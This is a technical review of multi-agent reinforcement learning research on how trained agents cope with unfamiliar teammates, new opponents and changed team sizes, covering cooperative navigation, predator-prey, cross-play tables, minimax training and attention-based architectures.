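Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained teams of three MADDPG agents on cooperative navigation for 100,000 episodes, using five random seeds. At each step, the reward was the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus one point per collision. The paper's formula omits the minus sign before the distance term, which would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) correctly describes the term as a summed negative distance.

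The researchers froze the trained agents and ran them for 4,000 episodes. In the run they report in detail, the team put exactly one agent on each landmark in 48% of episodes. Agent 1 took landmark 1 in 74% of those successful episodes, agent 2 took landmark 2 in 75%, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99%.

These favourites are entries in an agent's list of observations rather than fixed places, because the landmarks move to new random positions in every episode. Agent 3 went to whichever landmark was listed third. The percentages also imply that nearly all the successes came from two of the six possible ways to assign the landmarks. Agent 3 took landmark 3 in both. The other two agents split the remaining landmarks one way about three times out of four, and the other way the rest of the time. If the team had always chosen the assignment with the least travel, all six would have occurred about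 equally often.

To test whether a trained agent could go to a landmark other than the one it usually chose, Matiisen and colleagues replaced its two teammates with hand-written agents that each go straight to one fixed landmark. They called these "Sheldon" agents, after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch. The trained agent only has to go to the remaining landmark. Each of the three trained agents was tested with each landmark left free, giving nine tests of 4,000 episodes each. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. The figure in brackets is the share of the original team's successful episodes in which the trained agent took that landmark.

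| | Only landmark 1 free | Only landmark 2 free | Only landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% (74%) | 42% (25%) | 3% (1%) |
| Agent 2 | 28% (25%) | 75% (75%) | 2% (0%) |
| Agent 3 | 5% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 78% (99%) |

When the free landmark was the agent's favourite, the team succeeded 73% of the time on average. This is higher than the original team's 48% because the fixed partners always do their part. When the free landmark was one of the other two, the team succeeded 14% of the time on average.

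That 14% combines two different results. Agents 1 and 2 had sometimes swapped landmarks in training, and they succeeded 42% and 28% of the time with each other's usual landmarks. In the four cells where an agent had almost never taken the free landmark, success averaged 3%. A landmark listed third is no harder to reach than one listed first, so the difference comes from what each agent had practised. Across all nine cells, success averaged 33%, about a third lower than the original team's rate.

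The other training runs showed a similar pattern. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), the extended journal version of the study, reports averages across all five runs of 55.2% with the original teammates and 31.0% with fixed partners.

Matiisen and colleagues argue that the nine combinations of fixed partners cover practically every reasonable partner behaviour, since the other two agents must end up on some pair of landmarks. They also argue that because these partners are perfectly reliable, only the trained agent can cause a failure. Their reasoning is convincing if the question is which agent goes to which landmark. But real teammates may also hesitate, switch targets or compete for the same landmark, which the fixed partners never do.

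The fixed partners also don't steer around other agents. The average number of collisions rose from 0.50 with the original teammates to 6.29 with fixed partners. Even agents from the two training methods that adapted best averaged between 4.8 and 5.0 collisions, so the partners' behavior probably causes much of the increase.

### Information about a teammate's goal

An agent might fail this test because it cannot tell where its teammates are going. Matiisen and colleagues checked this with a linear probe, a simple model trained to extract one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Their probe predicts which landmark another agent will occupy at the end of the episode. It multiplies a hidden layer's 128 activations by a learned 128 × 3 matrix, adds three learned constants, and converts the result into a probability for each landmark. The researchers trained a separate probe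 for each of the episode's 25 steps.

Guessing a teammate's target would be right about a third of the time. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time in the 2018 paper. In the journal version, which used cross-validation and left out episodes where another agent's final landmark was ambiguous, accuracy was 55–80% and rose as the episode went on. Probes on the raw observations did little better than chance, so the first layer had transformed the positions into a form from which a linear model could extract a teammate's target. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, which is closer to the choice of action.

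The network infers its teammates' intentions only in a limited sense. It has no memory, so it estimates which landmark each teammate will cover from a single observation. Its estimates beat chance even at the first step, before anyone had moved, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect which landmark each teammate is closest to. One reviewer objected to calling a landmark or goal an "intention", and they responded by defining an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark.

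Agents seemed to have this information yet not go to the free landmark partly because the probe accuracies and the worst failures come from different agents. In ordinary MADDPG teams, agent 3 goes to landmark 3 so consistently that a probe can be right about it 99% of the time by always answering "landmark 3". The researchers therefore reported their main probe results for agents trained with a modified method that weakened these preferences. High accuracy for those agents is not strong evidence that the inflexible ones had equally useful information about their teammates.

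A probe also can't show that the policy uses the information the probe finds. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small example with two agents and three corridors, where neither agent observes which corridor the other has to take. A probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor at chance level at the start and with an F1 score of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect) by the fifth step. Altering the memory along the direction that the probe associated with a particular corridor slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its longer-term behaviour. The post suggests that the policy may depend on other directions in the network, so the result does not prove that the agent ignored its partner.

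Training probably matters most. Agent 3's teammates nearly always left landmark 3 free in the episodes that went well, so a policy that went there regardless of their goals lost very little. It had hardly any practice at going elsewhere when a teammate was on landmark 3. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the general point that replacing a partner changes the distribution of trajectories, so the policy faces situations different from those it was optimised for. The network may contain the information that landmark 1 is free, but training has not connected that information to going there.

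### Three changes to training

Matiisen and colleagues tried three ways to stop agents from developing favourite landmarks. The first was to shuffle the order of the agents at the start of every episode. The order determines where each teammate's data appears in an agent's observation, so an agent can no longer assume that the teammate listed first will go to a particular landmark. The second was to use one shared network for all three agents, which makes them effectively identical. The third was to use an ensemble of policies for each position, which Lowe and colleagues had proposed mainly for competitive tasks.

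The journal version gives each method's success rate. The last column is the standard deviation over the 45 tests with fixed partners, nine for each of the five training runs.

| Training method | With original teammates | With fixed partners | Standard deviation with fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MADDPG | 55.2% | 31.0% | 29.9 points |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% | 5.5 points |
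| Shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% | 5.3 points |
| Ensembles | 60.8% | 29.5% | 32.4 points |

Shuffling raised the average with fixed partners by 9 points. More importantly, after shuffling, agents did about equally well on all free landmarks, whereas ordinary agents did very well on some and almost always failed on others (last column). Success with their original teammates fell by 12 points, although with only five runs per method this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

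The shared network did slightly better with fixed partners than with copies of itself. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this to identical agents having similar preferences and often choosing the same landmark, whereas fixed partners never get in each other's way. Although sharing left no gap between the two tests, the agents it produced were mediocre in both. The researchers also found the method unstable. Some runs did surprisingly well with unseen partners, and others failed to learn a good policy.

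Ensembles gave the best result with original teammates and the worst with fixed partners. The policies in an ensemble started from different weights and learned from different samples of experience, but they still learned to favour particular landmarks. If every policy in position 3 learns to take landmark 3, a teammate trains with several networks that all behave the same way, and the variety in their weights does not prepare it for partners that behave differently.

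None of these methods solved the problem. The best average with fixed partners was 40.4%, while ordinary agents reached 73% in the detailed run when their favourite landmark was free. A fully flexible agent should come close to 73% on every landmark. The advantage of shuffling over ordinary MADDPG is also uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.044 was calculated as if 45 tests from five training runs were independent.

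### Predators from different algorithms

Hand-written partners can show that an agent is inflexible, but most studies are about trained teammates. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang and colleagues trained teams of three predators with five algorithms, then mixed agents from different teams. The prey always followed the same frozen policy, so only the teammates were unfamiliar. Each episode lasted 100 steps, and the team earned a point for each step in which at least two predators touched the prey. In the table below, the diagonal shows self-play scores and the other cells show M-N cross-play scores.

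| | VDN | QMIX | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | **14.3** | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| QMIX | 8.7 | **23.3** | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| IQL | 4.4 | 3.4 | **2.0** | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| IPPO | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | **17.0** | 8.8 |
| MAPPO | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.8 | **10.6** |

The five self-play scores average 13.4 and the ten mixed pairings average 3.7, a loss of about 73% by the proportional-loss formula. Self-play scores also poorly predict which algorithm will do best with unfamiliar teammates. QMIX scored 63% more than VDN in self-play, but both averaged about 4.3 when paired with the other algorithms.

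Some of the loss comes from differences in skill rather than clashing conventions. IQL scored 4.4 with VDN and 2.0 with itself, although the margins of error just overlap. IQL agents had hardly learned to hunt, so a better predator helped them, while a VDN team that included IQL agents had weaker hunters as well as unfamiliar teammates. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, avoid this problem in their own experiment by discarding policies with low self-play scores before mixing agents.

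Excluding IQL makes little difference here, as the average still falls by 72%, from 16.3 in self-play to 4.5 in mixed teams. The clearest case is VDN and IPPO, which scored 14.3 and 17.0 with their own teammates but 2.4 together. Both teams had learned to hunt well, but in incompatible ways. A catch needs two predators at the same moment, so a plausible cause is that the teams differed in when they approached or which side each predator came from.

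The mixed scores also depend on how closely related the algorithms are. VDN and QMIX, both value-based, scored 8.7 together, and IPPO and MAPPO, both forms of proximal policy optimisation, scored 8.8. The four pairings between these two groups averaged 2.4. Similar algorithms may produce similar hunting habits, in which case a partner trained with a closely related algorithm is an easier test of how well a policy works with unfamiliar teammates.

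Differences in code could also contribute, because the researchers used existing implementations of the value-based methods but wrote their own versions of IPPO and MAPPO. Wolski and colleagues examined this kind of effect in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They trained agents with 22 implementations of one algorithm, Other-Play, varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. But Other-Play is designed to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, so code might matter more for ordinary algorithms, which lack this protection.

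Agents can perform worse with unfamiliar teammates even when they were all trained with the same algorithm. When Wang and colleagues mixed agents from different seeds of the same algorithm, the mixed teams generally earned lower returns than teams that had trained together, both in predator-prey and in the StarCraft tasks they selected.

### Why navigation teams may mix well

Cooperative navigation was an exception, so Wang and colleagues dropped it, along with three StarCraft tasks. The small performance loss between seeds is surprising because Matiisen and colleagues had found severe failures on nearly the same task. Neither group ran the other's test, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

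The two findings may be compatible, because agents trained from different seeds may not be very different partners. Jha and colleagues warn that if training from every seed produces the same strategy, cross-play scores will be high even though the agents cannot adapt to a new one. Suppose every navigation team learns to send each agent to the landmark that involves the least travel. Performance would then drop little when agents from different seeds are paired, because they share a convention, but one of them could still fail with a partner that always goes to the same landmark, even when two others are closer.

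Matiisen and colleagues' agents may have had arbitrary favourites because they did not share parameters. Wang and colleagues used one network for all the agents in a team, and when Matiisen and colleagues did the same, the gap disappeared. A shared network has to work in every agent's position, which makes it harder to learn a fixed rule such as agent 3 always taking landmark 3. Random starting positions cannot explain the difference between the two studies, because both versions of the task have them.

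However, the two groups shared networks differently. Wang and colleagues included each agent's index in the input, which would allow favourites to return, whereas the 14-number observation of Matiisen and colleagues contains no index. Parameter sharing could therefore explain the mild result only if training made little use of the index, perhaps because a rule based on distance is easier to learn when all three agents train the same weights.

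Memory and training time could also matter. The policies of Wang and colleagues were recurrent, so they could infer a teammate's direction from its successive positions, and they trained for 20 million steps. The MADDPG agents had no memory and trained for 2.5 million steps. They succeeded only about 55% of the time with their own teammates, so longer training might have replaced some of their preferences with a better rule.

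The amount of randomness that training encourages can also determine whether seeds are compatible. Policy-gradient methods often include an entropy bonus, a term that favours less predictable actions. Forkel and colleagues proved that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus makes training converge to the same policy from any starting point, so cross-play equals self-play. In their three-action game, seeds split between the two conventions until the bonus weight reached a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, above which they all learned compatible policies. Much smaller weights can be enough in practice. In the card game Hanabi, ordinary IPPO agents with a weight of 0.05 and a recurrent network achieved almost perfect cross-play. Entropy bonuses could help explain why IPPO and MAPPO teams mixed well in navigation, but they explain less about the results for VDN, QMIX and IQL, for which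 Wang and colleagues list no entropy setting.

The scoring also differs. Matiisen and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if even one landmark was uncovered, whereas a return based on distance includes partial credit for the other two. This probably explains only a little of the disagreement, because the failures would also have been visible in the distance term. With fixed partners, the average distance from a landmark to the nearest agent rose from 0.221 to 0.299 (about 35%).

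An experiment could separate these explanations by training navigation teams with separate networks, with a shared network, and with a shared network that also receives the agent's index. It would then swap agents between teams trained from different seeds. If separate networks give agents arbitrary favourite landmarks, a single newcomer should fit in about one time in three. If sharing a network leads every team to the same distance rule, swapping agents should barely reduce performance. Adding the index would show whether that result depends on the agents being unable to tell themselves apart.

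## How do new opponents differ from new teammates?

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A matcher who flips the coin averages 0 against any opponent, even a new one or one that knows its strategy. An agent in the two-landmark game cannot protect its score this way, because either landmark fails if the partner chooses the same one.

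### What an equilibrium guarantees

Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by switching alone, and in this game both players' equilibrium policy is to flip the coin. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025), which deals with pursuit and evasion on graphs, states the property as

$$V^{\mu,\nu^*} \le V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} \le V^{\mu^*,\nu} \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \nu,$$

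where V is the first player's expected return, μ and ν are the two players' policies, and the stars mark the equilibrium. The right-hand inequality is what matters for new opponents. It puts a floor under the first player's return whatever policy ν the opponent uses, so it makes no difference whether ν appeared in training.

All equilibria of such a game also have the same value, so opponents don't need to share a convention. Suppose two training runs find different equilibria, and a tester pairs player 1 from one run with player 2 from the other. Player 1's policy guarantees at least the value of the game, and player 2's policy prevents player 1 from getting more, so both score what they would have scored against their training opponents. In the two-landmark game, each run also ends in an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by changing landmarks alone, but the mixed pair scores 0 instead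 of 1.

A cooperative agent can get a weaker guarantee. If it picks its landmark by coin flip, the team averages 0.5 whichever landmark the partner takes, which is half of what a matched pair gets. This assumes that the partner goes to a landmark. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game in which the partner also has a spoiling action that takes 1 from the team's reward whatever the other player does. A partner trained to minimise its teammate's reward always chooses this action, so Lauffer and colleagues only allow partners whose policy would be a best response to some possible teammate. With such partners, mixing evenly between the two conventions again guarantees an average of 0.5.

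A teammate's mistake lowers the shared score, whereas an opponent's mistake can only help a player using an equilibrium strategy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests that this is why agents trained among themselves did well against human experts at games such as Go and Dota. The argument is reliable only for policies near equilibrium. A policy fitted to one training opponent may respond badly to an unfamiliar move, even a weak one.

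### Why particle-world contests fall short

The rewards in these tasks are often not zero-sum. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* that an adversary may therefore have aims other than disrupting the team. In predator-prey, for example, the predators gain nothing when the prey is penalized for leaving the field, and a prey indifferent to that penalty could run away. An equilibrium guarantees only that an opponent cannot gain by changing its strategy, so it offers no protection from an opponent willing to hurt both sides.

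Most of the tasks also have a team on one side. Suppose two predators and a prey each choose the left or the right gap between obstacles, and the predators score 1 only if both choose the prey's gap. If the predators could share a secret coin flip, they would always go together and catch the prey half the time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) studies the usual case, in which teammates can plan together but must draw their actions independently. If the predators go left with probabilities p and q, the prey can hold them to

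$$\min\{\,pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\,\},$$

which is at most 1/4, reached when p = q = 1/2. The prey, for its part, cannot secure a catch rate below 1/2 against predators that know its policy, because both could go to whichever gap it uses more. In a two-player zero-sum game, what one side can secure and what the other can hold it to are the same number. Team games have no such theorem, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes.

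The same example has an even worse equilibrium, in which both predators always go left and the prey always goes right. The predators score 0, and neither can improve by changing its move alone. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) warns more generally that a team's worst-case value at an equilibrium can be much lower than the best it could secure. Any guarantee the predators do have covers only that pair, so it no longer applies if a stranger replaces one of them, even if the prey is familiar.

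Training may not reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, let the matcher show heads with probability 1/2 + x and the opponent with probability 1/2 + y. The matcher's expected winnings are 4xy, so the matcher shifts towards the side the opponent favours, while the opponent shifts away from the side the matcher favours. If both follow the gradient, their probabilities circle the equilibrium, moving further from it if the step size is fixed. In the two-landmark game, by contrast, the agents' small initial preferences reinforce each other until they settle. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) cites a proof that gradient descent can also fail to reach randomised equilibria in team games. MADDPG has a further problem because its update assumes deterministic policies, and every deterministic policy in matching pennies loses to some opponent.

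### Contests between algorithms

Researchers most often test policies against new opponents by setting one algorithm's agents against another's. Lowe and colleagues did this for predators and prey trained with MADDPG and DDPG, using three random seeds. The table gives the average number of times per episode that predators touched the prey.

| Prey's speed advantage | Predators | Touches against MADDPG prey | Touches against DDPG prey |
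|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| 30% | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| 100% | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| 100% | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

Lowe and colleagues emphasise that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey only 10.3 times. Both the predators and the prey differ between those two figures, so the gap does not measure how much better the MADDPG predators are. MADDPG predators made 6.7 more touches than DDPG predators against DDPG prey, but only 0.7 more against MADDPG prey. When the prey was twice as fast as the predators, MADDPG predators did better than DDPG predators against DDPG prey but worse against MADDPG prey. That reversal may be noise, given three seeds and so few touches, but the table still gives no reliable ranking of predators that would carry over to a new prey.

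The larger version of physical deception, with four cooperating agents and four landmarks, shows a similar reversal. The MADDPG adversary reached the target more often than the DDPG adversary against MADDPG teams (28.3% versus 19.8%), but less often against DDPG teams (32.1% versus 35.8%).

These opponents may not have been unseen. In covert communication, Eve only listens, so replacing one frozen Eve with another cannot change how often Bob recovers Alice's message. Yet when Alice and Bob used DDPG, Bob succeeded 92.7% of the time with a DDPG Eve and 65.3% with a MADDPG Eve. Differences between seeds could explain some of this gap, but the most likely explanation is that Alice and Bob trained alongside each Eve. If so, the contests measure how well two algorithms learn against each other rather than how well a trained policy performs against an unseen opponent.

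A later contest, between MATD3 and MADDPG, raises the same doubt. Ackermann and colleagues created MATD3 by giving each MADDPG agent a second critic, training on the lower of the two critics' estimates, and updating the policy only once for every two critic updates. In 20 trials per combination, MATD3 beat MADDPG in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey but lost in covert communication. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a stable strategy can beat every behaviour of the lone opponent in the first three tasks, whereas in covert communication Alice and Bob do well by changing their code quickly, which the delayed updates prevent. Longer delays did help in every task except covert communication, where they made Eve better at decrypting the message. But this explanation requires both sides to be learning during the contest, because a frozen policy cannot change its code.

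Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, report cross-play between policies from different methods. All the methods use fictitious play, in which each round trains an approximate best response to the average of the opponent's earlier policies and adds it to the agent's own average:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{BR}.$$

In matching pennies, this average converges to even odds even though the best responses keep switching between heads and tails. DiffFP is distinctive because it trains the best response as a diffusion policy. Such a policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so it can represent several good actions in the same situation. The comparison versions used SAC and TD3, two standard actor-critic algorithms, and QSM, another method based on removing noise.

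In predator-prey, DiffFP prey escaped in 81% of games against SAC predators, 89% against TD3 predators and 64% against QSM predators. DiffFP predators did less well, beating SAC prey in 25% of games, while QSM predators beat SAC prey in 58%. A method can therefore produce strong prey and mediocre predators, and averaging over roles would hide this difference.

Even genuine cross-play tests a policy only against the opponents in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock beats any number of opponents that always play scissors, but loses every game to one that always plays paper.

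### Training for the worst case

One way to prepare for unknown opponents is to assume during training that the opponent will do the most damaging thing available. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced this idea to the field with an algorithm called minimax-Q. It learns a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action, then sets the value of a state to

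$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{o}\ \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o).$$

The agent picks the action probabilities π that give the best result against the opponent's most harmful reply. A linear program finds these probabilities exactly when there are only a few actions. An exact solution is impractical in many particle-world experiments because their actions are continuous.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, M3DDPG, approximates the worst case inside MADDPG's critic. If agent j changes its action by a small amount $\varepsilon_j$, agent i's estimated return changes by roughly $\varepsilon_j \cdot g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the estimate with respect to that action. Among all changes of a given length $\alpha_j$, the most harmful one points directly against the gradient. M3DDPG therefore takes one step in that direction for every other agent and uses the target

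$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',\, a_1'+\varepsilon_1,\, \dots,\, a_i',\, \dots,\, a_N'+\varepsilon_N), \qquad \varepsilon_j = -\alpha_j \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

Suppose an opponent's next push is (0.60, −0.20), the gradient is (3, 4) and α is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the shift is (−0.06, −0.08). The critic evaluates the push as (0.54, −0.28), and its estimate falls by about 0.5. The policy update shifts the other agents' actions in the same way, which favours actions that still work after the shift. The opponents never carry out the shifted actions, so the agent gains no experience against different behaviour.

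When α is 0, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A very small α gives little protection, while a large one makes the linear approximation inaccurate and can stop the agents from learning. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Although they had reason to shift only the opponents' actions, they found that smaller shifts to teammates' actions also improved the policies.

M3DDPG and MADDPG agents played against each other in covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey, with the same 2,500 starting configurations for every comparison. In all four tasks, the cooperating side scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG adversary, and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG adversary. M3DDPG therefore improved on MADDPG both as the cooperating side and as the adversary.

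Li and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step explores only the locally worst situation, so an opponent with a drastically different strategy may still cause trouble. An unseen opponent may push left where the training opponent pushed right, which is a far bigger change than the shifts from one gradient step. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) found that M3DDPG and two related defences failed against strong adversaries, because large shifts made the policies too conservative and small shifts left them too weak. Guo, Liu and Zhou's *SAJA* (2025) also defeated M3DDPG in a particle-world predator-prey task, but by tampering with the team's own observations and actions rather than adding a new opponent.

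Policies trained for the worst case can also score fewer points against weak opponents. M3DDPG's contests with MADDPG show no such loss, but Littman's experiment with a small grid soccer game does. All his policies won over 99% of games against a player that moved at random. However, an ordinary Q-learner trained against that player finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while a minimax-Q agent trained against the same player finished 6,500. The Q-learner had learned to score quickly against an opponent that hardly defended.

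Against a hand-written player, the two minimax-Q agents won 48.1% and 53.7% of games. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won 76.3%, and the one trained against the random player won 26.1%. Littman attributes the 76.3% to luck, because that agent happened to learn a perfect defence against this player. Minimax training avoided a loss as heavy as the second Q-learner's, but it also removed the chance of a win as large as the first's.

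### Training a new opponent against a frozen policy

A more demanding test is to freeze a policy and train a new opponent to beat it. When Littman did this, the minimax-Q agents won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their new opponents. An equilibrium policy would have broken even, so minimax-Q had not fully converged. Neither Q-learner won a game, though one had convincingly beaten the hand-written player. Both had learned deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

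Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their four particle-world tasks. They froze the cooperating team and used DDPG to train a new adversary from scratch on the negative of the team's reward, which made each task zero-sum. M3DDPG teams kept a higher reward than MADDPG teams in every task. How much the adversary can achieve depends on the task. In covert communication it still lacks the secret key, while in physical deception it can learn to infer the target from the frozen team's first movements.

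In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) attacked self-play policies in keep-away by training new opponents against them. They made the game zero-sum, so the agent that knows the target earns reward for being closer to it than its opponent is. The attack failed in the basic task. They then added a channel that let the players send each other any of 50 symbols, without changing the physics or the rewards. In this version, new opponents playing the informed agent earned almost twice the self-play return after 25 million training steps, the same number the original policies had received.

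New opponents in the other role needed about 20 million steps to match the self-play return, and after 50 million their return was only slightly higher. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the difference comes from what each player knows. The uninformed player has to watch its opponent to work out which landmark is the target, and the informed player can learn movements that mislead it.

The failed attack in the basic task fits their view that policies are easier to exploit when observations and actions have more dimensions. Results from StarCraft, a larger game, also fit this view. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attackers reduced win rates on four StarCraft maps from at least 95% to at most 10%.

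An exploiter, which is trained to beat a fixed policy, may fail only because it is a poor attacker, so *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) treats its gain as a lower bound on the policy's true weakness. The paper trains three exploiters by different methods against the same policy and reports the largest gain. For games too large for an exact calculation, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new exploiter from scratch for 10,000 updates against each saved policy and uses head-to-head matches only as a supplement.

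Low exploitability estimates can be misleading even when they look stable. In Karthikeyan and Pant's racing task, the SAC and TD3 versions appeared to converge to low exploitability, yet TD3 cars often drove in loops and SAC cars frequently left the track. DiffFP had the lowest estimate in their two particle-world tasks, physical deception and predator-prey, which is encouraging, but those estimates could also be misleading.

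Some recent work on cautious training does not include a new opponent. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) trains two predators and a prey together in its predator-prey experiment, then freezes that same prey to create a cooperative task for the predators.

The obvious fix, training the policy further against the opponent that beat it, can leave it vulnerable to new opponents. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier attempt with simulated robots, in which some attackers won by falling over and curling into a ball, a poor strategy against most opponents. Further training made the defeated policy robust to the attacker it had practised against, but worse against its original, ordinary opponent. A new attacker trained from scratch also beat the retrained policy.

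## What happens when the number or types of agents change?

A cooperative navigation policy trained in a team of three usually can't run with a fourth agent and landmark, because each agent's observation grows from 18 numbers to 24. Keeping only the first 18 would let the policy run, but many of them would be in the wrong places. Inputs 11 and 12, which held the first teammate's position during training, would hold the fourth landmark's. The last four inputs, which were always zero, would hold the positions of two teammates.

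Padding causes less obvious problems. A programmer can build the network for six agents and fill the unused inputs with zeros, but positions in this task are relative, so a pair of zeros also describes a teammate standing exactly where the agent is. An input that is always zero also gives its weights no gradient, so when a fifth agent appears, its position passes through weights that still have their random starting values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *ADAPT* that padding wastes computation in small teams and fails once a team exceeds the planned maximum.

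### Networks that accept any number of agents

The usual solution is to process each teammate, opponent or landmark separately. A small network called an encoder turns the description of entity j into a vector $e_j$. The same encoder handles every entity of a given type, so a tenth teammate needs no new weights. The policy then has to combine these vectors into a summary of fixed length. Attention does this with a weighted average:

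$$v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta_{ij})}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\beta_{ik})},$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is a learned score for how relevant entity j is to agent i. Graph neural networks achieve much the same by treating agents as nodes and passing information between them, with the same weights for every node.

These designs accept a larger team, but the summary still changes with the number of entities because the attention weights always sum to 1. If an approaching predator scores 2 points higher than everything else in view, it gets 88% of the weight beside one other entity, but only 51% beside seven. A weighted average can also hide the number of entities, since three identical vectors have the same average as one. In *FlickerFusion*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the decline in performance with larger teams to the network never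 having trained on so many entities.

Even with a perfect summary, the agents would still need to know how to coordinate. In navigation, going from three agents to five raises the number of pairs that can collide from 3 to 10, and the number of ways to assign each agent its own landmark from 6 to 120. If there are more agents than landmarks, some agents need to stay out of the way, which the policy may never have been trained to do.

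### Team size and the ratio of predators to prey

Zhang and colleagues tested how well predators perform with new team sizes in a simplified version of predator-prey. There are no obstacles, and the prey move at random unless they leave the field, when they head straight back. The predators win if they catch every prey at least once. The researchers trained one set of policies with three predators and three prey, another with four predators and two prey, and tested both on six larger combinations without further training. The table shows the percentage of episodes won with their method, ADAPT, and with UPDeT, an earlier attention-based design.

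| Test team | ADAPT, trained 3 against 3 | UPDeT, trained 3 against 3 | ADAPT, trained 4 against 2 | UPDeT, trained 4 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predators, 4 prey | 98.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 91.2 |
| 20 predators, 10 prey | 91.8 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 72.0 |
| 8 predators, 8 prey | 87.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 45.8 |
| 20 predators, 20 prey | 79.2 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 42.0 |
| 4 predators, 6 prey | 81.3 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 33.6 |
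| 10 predators, 12 prey | 73.5 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 29.4 |

The ratio of predators to prey mattered more than the number of agents. In every column, 20 predators chasing 10 prey won more often than 4 predators chasing 6, even though the larger group is much further from the training size. Size also had an effect. Win rates fell by 7 to 19 points between the first two rows, which have the same ratio.

Some of these declines reflect harder tasks. Six prey are harder for four predators to catch, and Zhang and colleagues did not train separate policies on the test teams to show what was achievable. But difficulty can't explain differences within a row, where the test task is the same. With four predators and six prey, UPDeT won 81.0% of episodes after training on equal numbers of predators and prey, but 33.6% after training with two predators per prey. The network could process the new team sizes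 in both cases, so the difference must come from what it learned in training.

### Which policy should an extra agent use?

If all agents share one network, an extra agent can use another copy of it. But if three predators have learned separate policies, it is unclear which one a fourth should follow. The simplest answer is to duplicate existing policies. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for two of the methods it compared, and left out a third because its architecture could not accept a new team size. The paper's own method uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each agent's policy corresponds to a point in a learned space of behaviours, so the method handles a larger team by sampling more points. In tests that included navigation, dispersion and football, the method's performance stayed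 stable as the number of agents moved beyond the training range.

Zhang and colleagues instead choose among the trained policies action by action. In ADAPT, each agent trains its own Q-network from its own observations. At test time, every trained network evaluates an agent's current observation and proposes an action. A simple way to choose is by majority vote, but most of the networks may be wrong. The researchers therefore compute an index called FINE for each network k:

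$$F_k = \frac{\max_u Q_k(o_t, u)}{\max_u Q_k(o_0, u)},$$

which divides its current estimate of future reward by its estimate at the start of the episode. The agent takes the action proposed by the network with the highest index. Suppose network A's estimate was 100 at the start and is 50 now, while network B's was 40 and is 30. The indices are 0.50 and 0.75, so the agent follows B, although A's current estimate is higher. The division is useful because some networks overestimate more than others. If a network doubles every value, the ratio doesn't change.

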